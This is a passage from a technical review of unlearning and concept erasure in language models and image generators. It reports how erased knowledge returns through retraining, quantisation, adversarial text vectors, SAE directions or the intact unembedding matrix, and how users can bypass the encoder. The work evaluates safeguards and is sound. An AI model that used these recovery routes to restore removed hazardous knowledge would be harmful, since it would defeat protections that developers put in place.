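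Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to gradient difference that stops the negative contributions from growing, calling the method SSIUU. They used each method to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn facts about celebrities, then retrained the model on a tenth of those facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the rest rose from 0% to 68% after gradient ascent, 53% after RMU and 48% after gradient difference, but only to 18% after NPO and 15% after SSIUU.

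In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in personal data, such as email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. They tested 19 unlearning methods with direct questions, examples in the prompt and further training. Most methods mainly changed the final layers and left the middle layers' representations largely unchanged, so retraining could easily restore the data. A version that intervened in many layers did better, but retraining still recovered about 30% of the private details.

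Removing one person's details also made the model forget other people's. This effect was strongest when the two sets of details had pushed the weights in similar directions during training (a correlation of 0.73). Whether the people had exchanged emails made no difference, so a developer can't rely on obvious connections between people to predict which details an edit has affected.

### Recovery that nobody intended

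If an edit only hides knowledge, someone may accidentally restore it. For example, a company might do so by training an unlearned model to answer customers politely. Yang and colleagues simulated this by training unlearned models on 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to the forgotten facts. With the existing methods, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 0% to between 14% and 33% in Llama, and to between 18% and 64% in a Qwen model. With SSIUU, it rose to 13% in both models.

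Much of this apparent recovery may be guessing. The researchers stopped unlearning when accuracy had fallen to 33%, the level of random guessing, and the later test seems to count only questions the model got wrong at that point. A model that guessed again would get about a third of those right, and only the 64% for gradient ascent in Qwen is well above that. Guessing may also account for some results after retraining on a tenth of the facts, but those for gradient ascent, RMU and gradient difference are too high to be guesses.

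A later edit can also undo an earlier one. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, by Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), gradient ascent on biology questions reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy on them from 64.0% to 36.3%. Biology accuracy rose to 41.1% after the team unlearned chemistry and to 44.7% after they also unlearned physics, which reversed nearly a third of the loss. In most layers, the gradients for forgetting the different subjects pointed in partly opposite directions, so a step that removed one subject tended to restore another. This matters for developers who receive removal requests one at a time, for example from different rights holders.

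Their solution is to insert a projection after certain layers:

$$P=I-Q^{\mathsf T}Q$$

The rows of $Q$ are perpendicular unit directions that are prominent in text about the unwanted subject and nearly absent from text about other subjects. This is ablation with several directions at once. Directions for new subjects can be added to $Q$ without dropping earlier ones. After the model was retrained on related biology topics, its accuracy on the forgotten topic was 38.3%, compared with at least 50.6% for the other methods.

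Later layers can't reconstruct what a projection removes from an activation. But if the projection remains a separate step in the model, anyone with a copy of the model can take it out, just as they can turn off steering. The retraining test left the projection in place, so it doesn't show what happens when someone takes it out.

*Quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, can also bring knowledge back. With four bits, a weight can have only 16 values. Suppose those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both round to 0.4, and the edit to that weight disappears. Keeping weight changes small helps an unlearning method protect the model's other abilities, but it also makes rounding more likely to erase the edits.

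Che et al. and Chen et al. both cite work showing that quantisation can make unlearning fail. Many people run open-weight models only in quantised form, so a developer should repeat the knowledge tests on both the original model and the quantised versions people are likely to use.

### Editing the token embeddings as well

Most weight edits change the feed-forward blocks or the layers around them. Suslik and colleagues suspected that these edits leave too much knowledge behind, because some of it is in the embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting vector. The vector for "Hogwarts" may already carry information about Harry Potter before the first layer runs, and retraining could rebuild the rest from it. Their method, EMBER, removes that information and can be combined with other edits.

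EMBER first collects the tokens that appear in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. It arranges their embeddings as the columns of a matrix $E$ and approximates it as a product of two others:

$$E\approx ZY$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a direction that several tokens share, and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of it in token $t$. The method keeps only the largest 1% of the amounts for each direction, so that each one describes a small group of tokens. It then looks for directions that are at least twice as strong, on average, in tokens found only in the concept's sentences as in tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model checks whether those directions really concern the concept. For the set $C$ of directions that pass, EMBER changes each affected token's embedding $e_t$ to

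$$e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in C}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

If "Hogwarts" were made up of 3 units of a Harry Potter direction and 2 of a school direction, setting $\delta$ to 1 would remove the 3 units and leave the 2. Larger values subtract more of the Harry Potter direction than was present, which often works better.

Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts, including guns, and combined EMBER with RMU, CRISP and a third method, SNMF, which finds features in the feed-forward blocks in a similar way to EMBER and projects them out of the blocks' weights. To test for hidden knowledge, the team retrained each edited model on text about the concept that left out the answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B:

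| Method | Multiple choice | Open questions | Multiple choice after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 67.1% | Not tested |
| RMU | 22.8% | 4.2% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 8.1% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 4.8% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 10.8% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 6.7% | 35% |

RMU's score before retraining was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but retraining restored most of what the model had lost. EMBER hardly changed the score before retraining but lowered the score after retraining by 23 points. The lowest score after retraining, 35%, is only 10 points above guessing.

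Both SNMF and EMBER contributed to the 35% result. EMBER alone left multiple-choice accuracy at 45.8%. In repeated runs on five of the concepts, retraining brought Llama to 54% after SNMF alone and 41% after SNMF with EMBER. Suslik and colleagues suggest that finding and editing particular features resists relearning better than training the model to forget. In earlier tests, Llama regained 65% of its original accuracy after PISCES, which also edits features, and more than 90% after the other methods.

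The results for Gemma 2 2B were weaker. EMBER lowered post-retraining accuracy from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP. With SNMF, retraining added only about 6 points, as it did in Llama, but Gemma's accuracy before retraining was already 37.7%.

EMBER's effect depends on the direction of the edit as well as on which tokens it changes. When the team added random noise to the same embeddings, Llama still answered 76.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 45.8% after EMBER.

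### What the embedding edit leaves open

Guessing explains part of the gap between multiple choice and open questions, but the way settings are tuned also matters. In a test on eight concepts, settings tuned on multiple choice also worked on open questions, but the reverse was often not true. With CRISP in Llama, multiple-choice accuracy was 38.3% after tuning on multiple choice and 61.0% after tuning on open questions. RMU was an exception, at about 25% either way. A developer who tunes only on open questions could therefore release a model that rarely produces the facts but still answers most multiple-choice questions about them correctly.

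SNMF with EMBER reduced Llama's accuracy on similar topics from 92.4% to 76.4% and its MMLU score from 65.0% to 60.4%. Most of that damage seems to come from SNMF, which scored slightly lower on both without EMBER. EMBER's embedding edit changed at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama, about 0.14% of its vocabulary, but the model can fail badly when one of those tokens comes up. After Valentine's Day was removed, Llama described the scent of a rose normally, but when asked for a romantic film, it began a list and then got stuck repeating itself.

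EMBER edits English tokens, so the same concept could survive in another language. A child who writes to the chatbot in Polish would mostly use tokens that the edit didn't change. The edit also doesn't change the final matrix, which turns vectors into token scores. In some models, including Gemma, this matrix has the same values as the original embeddings. Suslik and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable attacker could use the intact copy to reverse the edit, though they didn't test this.

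### Never putting the knowledge in the weights

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that hazardous knowledge, unlike copyrighted text, must be truly forgotten. No method it reviews reliably achieves that, so a developer can instead aim for weights that never held the knowledge.

One way to make a concept harder to recover is to filter it out of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses this approach to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. If the model never saw the material, a few steps of training on harmless data cannot bring it back. An attacker has to find the material and train the model on it, which takes expertise, data and computing power. Undoing an unlearning edit may take very little of any of these.

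Filtering is possible only before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and train again because the datasets are so large. The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as the concept. A strict filter for hazardous biology may remove useful medicine, and a loose one leaves hazardous passages in. Personal information is even harder to filter. Chen and colleagues point out that it is scattered through enormous text collections and mixed with harmless material, so finding every instance is practically impossible. A model may also infer some missing facts from the remaining data.

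In 2025, researchers proposed another approach, which is to unlearn first and then *distil*. The developer makes an existing model forget the concept, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. In the rough picture of hidden facts, the old model has a 6 for "Hedwig" and a 6 against it, but the new model is trained only on the total of zero, so nothing in its training would lead it to learn either part.

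Distillation doesn't require the developer to find every hazardous passage in the original data. But it involves training another model, which takes far more compute than an ordinary edit, and the new model can be only as good as the one it imitates. If the unlearned model still gives the correct answer slightly more probability than the alternatives, the new one can learn to do the same. If unlearning has damaged the old model's writing, the new one will learn to write badly too, so a copy of the TAR model from Che and colleagues' experiments would be of little use.

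With either approach, anyone who can train the model and has suitable text can still teach it the concept. TAR is designed to make this harder, whereas an ordinary model without the knowledge would learn it in the usual way. It is therefore useful to compare the data and computing an attacker needs with what they would need to teach a model that had never encountered the subject.

Neither approach stops a user from supplying the facts in the prompt, as with the pasted chapter of Harry Potter, and a model connected to a search engine could retrieve them. A user with the right papers on hazardous biology might get help interpreting them from a model that was not trained on them. To keep the concept out of the outputs in those cases, a developer still needs a prohibition, steering or a filter while the model is running.

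## The same choice in image generators

The developer of a children's drawing app has the same three options as the developer of a chatbot: write the exclusion into the prompt, steer the generator while it runs, or edit its weights. The results differ in some respects from those in chatbots, partly because many image generators use one network to encode the prompt and another to generate the image.

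### From prompt to picture

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, describe how version 1.4 reads a prompt. A text encoder called CLIP converts it into 77 vectors, one for each token position. A second network, the denoiser, receives these vectors through *cross-attention* layers, which relate each patch of the picture to the words, and predicts the noise in the unfinished picture $x$. Software removes some of that noise, and the process repeats, often for 30 to 50 steps. To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the denoiser makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt $p$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. *Classifier-free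 guidance* then exaggerates the difference by a strength $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x,p)+w\,[\epsilon(x,p)-\epsilon(x,\varnothing)]$$

### Written exclusions

In image generators, the simplest counterpart to a prohibition is a prompt such as "draw despair without a cat". Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried such prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Do not think about pink elephant!*, and 75.54% of them produced a picture containing the excluded object. Few pictures of despair would otherwise contain a cat, so the exclusion itself probably put it there, although the team reported no test of prompts that did not mention a cat.

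The cause seems to lie largely in the text encoder. Hwang and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for phrases of the form "A not B" had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to the sum of the vectors for A and B, but only 0.27 to their difference. The denoiser therefore receives something close to "despair and a cat". They also blame attention, which combines tokens by weighted averages and so can't easily subtract one from another. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because language models use it too and often leave out a concept when told to.

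Naming a substitute in the prompt, by asking for one object "instead of" another, raised the share of pictures without the unwanted object from 24.46% to 48.22%. The pink elephant experiments on chatbots did not include this comparison.

Newer generators still handle exclusions badly. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested six, including FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and GPT-Image-1.5, on pairs of prompts like "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp". Depending on the generator, the concept was clearly present in both pictures for 8% to 19% of pairs, and the exclusion only partly suppressed it in another 9% to 25%. Most of the other pairs couldn't be classified because the automatic checks didn't find the concept clearly even when the prompt asked for it.

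Gautam and colleagues compared prompts that excluded a concept with prompts that requested it. The concept almost never appeared *only* when the prompt excluded it, so generators don't reverse the instruction. This doesn't rule out the effect that Hwang and colleagues described, because that would require a comparison with prompts that never mentioned the concept.

Excluding a property can be harder than asking for it. In *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), nine of eleven generator configurations did worse on a single negated statement than on a positive one. Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for "a non-red cup", even though any other colour would have been correct.

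Some services have a language model rewrite the prompt first, but this doesn't help if the new version still mentions the object. DALL-E 3 turned "draw love, without white bear" into a long description that again excluded white bears, then drew one. A developer could instead have the rewriting model delete every mention of the object.

### Negative prompts

Many image generators also accept a *negative prompt*, a separate description of what to leave out. The software puts it in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

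$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x,p_+)+w\,[\epsilon(x,p_+)-\epsilon(x,p_-)]$$

As an invented example, suppose that $w=7$ and that the main prompt, "a portrait of a professor", pushes the picture towards glasses by 2 units. If an empty prompt pushes by 0.5, guidance raises the total to $2+7(1.5)=12.5$. If the negative prompt "glasses" also pushes by 2, the total stays at 2, and if it pushes by 3, the total is $-5$. A negative prompt is written in words, but the generator subtracts its push at every step, so it is more like steering than a prohibition. *VSF* (2025) gives the same formula for newer generators that predict a velocity instead of noise.

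Timing matters because the two predictions influence each other only through the unfinished picture. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that when Stable Diffusion 2 ran for 30 steps, negative prompts naming objects had their strongest effect around step 5. Before then there was little to cancel. When the negative prompt located an object too late, the object stayed in the picture.

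A negative prompt can even create the object it is meant to exclude. In one example, Ban and colleagues generated a portrait without glasses, but glasses appeared when they used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps. They explain that subtracting a glasses-shaped pattern from a plain background still leaves a glasses-shaped pattern, which later steps develop into glasses. They recommend starting the negative prompt after the first few steps.

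*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) automates the choice of negative prompt. Its system stores several descriptions of a broad concept, compares each request with them, and uses the closest one as a negative prompt if it is similar enough. Like a gate on a language model, it has no effect on requests it fails to recognise.

### Steering the denoiser

A developer can also change the denoiser's activations directly. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) describes a method that works on both kinds of model. It collects activations from prompts with and without a concept, then fits a scale $\omega$ and a shift $\beta$ that turn the first set into the second. During generation, each activation $a$ becomes

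$$(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,(\omega a+\beta)$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full change). The paper found that the generators SDXL and FLUX.1 still tended to draw pink elephants, white bears and gorillas that the prompt excluded, even when SDXL also had a negative prompt. With steering, a pink elephant gradually disappeared as $\lambda$ rose, and the rest of the scene largely survived. The same method cut toxic output in Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 7.5.

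Steering through sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has worked less well. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE systems for removing objects. The SAE features located objects precisely, but giving them negative values pushed many activations outside their normal range. A judge model found visible faults, such as grey patches, in 43% to 61% of the steered pictures, compared with 1% or 2% of ordinary ones. In the fast generator SDXL Turbo, steering damaged 61% of pictures and removed the object from only 14%.

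Cassano and colleagues therefore used the SAE only as a detector. Where it found the object, they replaced the activation with one from elsewhere in the same picture. Faults fell to between 8% and 22.5%, and replacement removed about as much as steering in three systems and more in the fourth. For one system, human raters found faults in 90.7% of the pictures made with steering and 10.0% of those made with replacement.

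The replacement method didn't make removal much harder to attack. With that system, an automated search for adversarial prompt openings reduced the share of pictures without the object from 97.6% to 57.5% under steering and from 91.1% to 56.2% under replacement. *AxBench* had already found that SAE features steered language models poorly, so the results from both kinds of model are a reason to use SAE features for detection rather than steering.

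### ESD and UCE

Two methods from 2023 still serve as the usual baselines for weight erasure. *Unified Concept Editing* (UCE) calculates new values for the cross-attention matrices that read the text encoder's vectors. For one such matrix $W$, let the columns of $K_1$ be the vectors for the concept, those of $K_*$ the vectors for a replacement, and those of $K_0$ the vectors for concepts to preserve. In its basic form, UCE adds

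$$\Delta=W(K_*-K_1)\,K_1^{\mathsf T}\,(K_0K_0^{\mathsf T}+K_1K_1^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

If the developer replaces "rifle" with "fishing rod", the denoiser receives roughly the same input from "rifle" as it used to receive from "fishing rod". The edit uses MEMIT's formula with text vectors as the keys.

*Erased Stable Diffusion* (ESD) uses training. With $\epsilon_0$ for the original model and $c$ for the concept, it minimises

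$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x,c)-\big(\epsilon_0(x,\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon_0(x,c)-\epsilon_0(x,\varnothing)]\big)\big\|^2$$

so the edited model $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to respond to the concept's name as if guidance were pushing away from it. In effect, this stores a negative prompt in the weights. ELM later used a similar idea for language models, with ratios of probabilities in place of differences in noise. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, give a more general version that adds a term to keep other concepts steady.

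Both methods can badly damage other concepts. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, Cassano and colleagues report that ESD removed the target from 92% of pictures, but a classifier recognised the right object in only 56% of pictures of other things. The figures for UCE were 94% and 39%. A later method, SalUn, removed the target from 87% of pictures and kept 96% of the others recognisable, so damage on this scale isn't inevitable.

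### Gone or dormant

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between methods that steer a generator away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to draw the concept. They erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then searched for a new text vector that would bring each one back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. STEREO trains against adversarial prompts. Of the two versions of ESD, ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and ESD-u trains the denoiser more broadly.

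| Method | After erasure | With the new vector | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The two most resistant methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so part of their resistance may come from making the generator worse overall. The same doubt applies to TAR in language models.

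Small changes to the weights also revive erased concepts. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD cut recognition from 74.88% to 0.48%, and about 200 steps of training with ESD's objective reversed raised it to 76.68%. After UCE, recognition was 11.24%, and training on a few example pictures raised it to 58.25%. They timed the recovery of one object, which took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

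Newer models have the same problem. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, retrained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer FLUX.1-dev that had been edited with six erasure methods. On average, the share of test prompts that produced nudity rose from 8.60% to 40.29% in Stable Diffusion and from 7.60% to 50.47% in FLUX. Violence rose from 21.33% to 71.44% in FLUX. But the method uses the unerased model as a teacher, and anyone who has that model could generate the images directly, so the result is more useful as a test of the erasure than as a measure of practical risk.

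In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) added SAE directions to the activations of edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, without further changing the weights or the prompts. Bicycles returned in 81% to 100% of pictures, depending on the erasure method, and nudity in 48% to 77%. Pikachu returned in at most 25%, and Monet's style never did. Random directions usually had almost no effect. These figures lean high because the team reported the better of two settings in each case, and some pictures contained only textures or parts of the object.

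Recovery is fast and hard to interpret, as it is in language models. Each test supplies some information about the concept, because people normally use optimised text vectors and training on example pictures to teach a generator things it has never drawn, and the directions that Shi and colleagues added came from the original model. A stricter test would run the same recovery on a generator trained without the concept, as Deeb and Roger did with invented birthdays. Even so, if the generator were learning from nothing, it would be hard to explain how 200 steps restored ten objects to their original level.

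### The text encoder as a separate point of control

The developer of a diffusion model can change the text encoder, which only reads the prompt, and leave the denoiser alone. A language model has no such separate part. *SpaceVLM* (2025) removed excluded concepts from CLIP's vector before passing it to GALIP, an older kind of generator. This improved GALIP's handling of 107 exclusions by up to 37%.

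Replacing the encoder has had mixed results. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) reports that CoN-CLIP, an encoder trained on negation, made Stable Diffusion much better at leaving objects out but worse at including the ones the prompt asked for. Elfatairy and colleagues found that NegationCLIP, another such encoder, raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. A denoiser trained with one encoder may not make good use of another's output.

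Shivam and colleagues steered the encoder itself to remove famous people without affecting others who resemble them. At full strength, their method is one-sided ablation applied to the SAE feature strengths at each token, with the neutral point corrected to the average strength in prompts about other people. The method also responds to descriptions. "CEO of Tesla" activated Elon Musk's direction 63% as strongly as his name did.

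With the same prompts and random starting noise, faces generated before and after steering had an average similarity of 0.160 for the eight targets and 0.760 for people close to them, such as Joe Biden when the target was Barack Obama. Some of the apparent removal may be damage to the pictures, because the software found no face in 20.8% of the target pictures. The directions for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi overlapped more than most, so removing one could still affect the other.

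The SAE made the removal more selective. The same operation on ordinary activations removed the targets slightly better, but similarity for the neighbours fell from 0.848 to 0.722. This result is more favourable to SAE steering than the one Cassano and colleagues obtained in the denoiser, though the two teams used different operations and different networks.

Like other steering methods, Shivam and colleagues' method offers no protection against a user who controls the code. Blocking the text route also leaves the denoiser able to draw the concept. *VisualErase* (2026) describes attacks that recover erased concepts without using text, and a user may similarly bypass the encoder by uploading part of a picture for the generator to complete.

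Generators that produce a picture token by token, as a language model writes text, may not have this separate point of control. *EAR* (2025) notes that few erasure methods exist for them so far, so it is unclear how much of the evidence from diffusion models applies.
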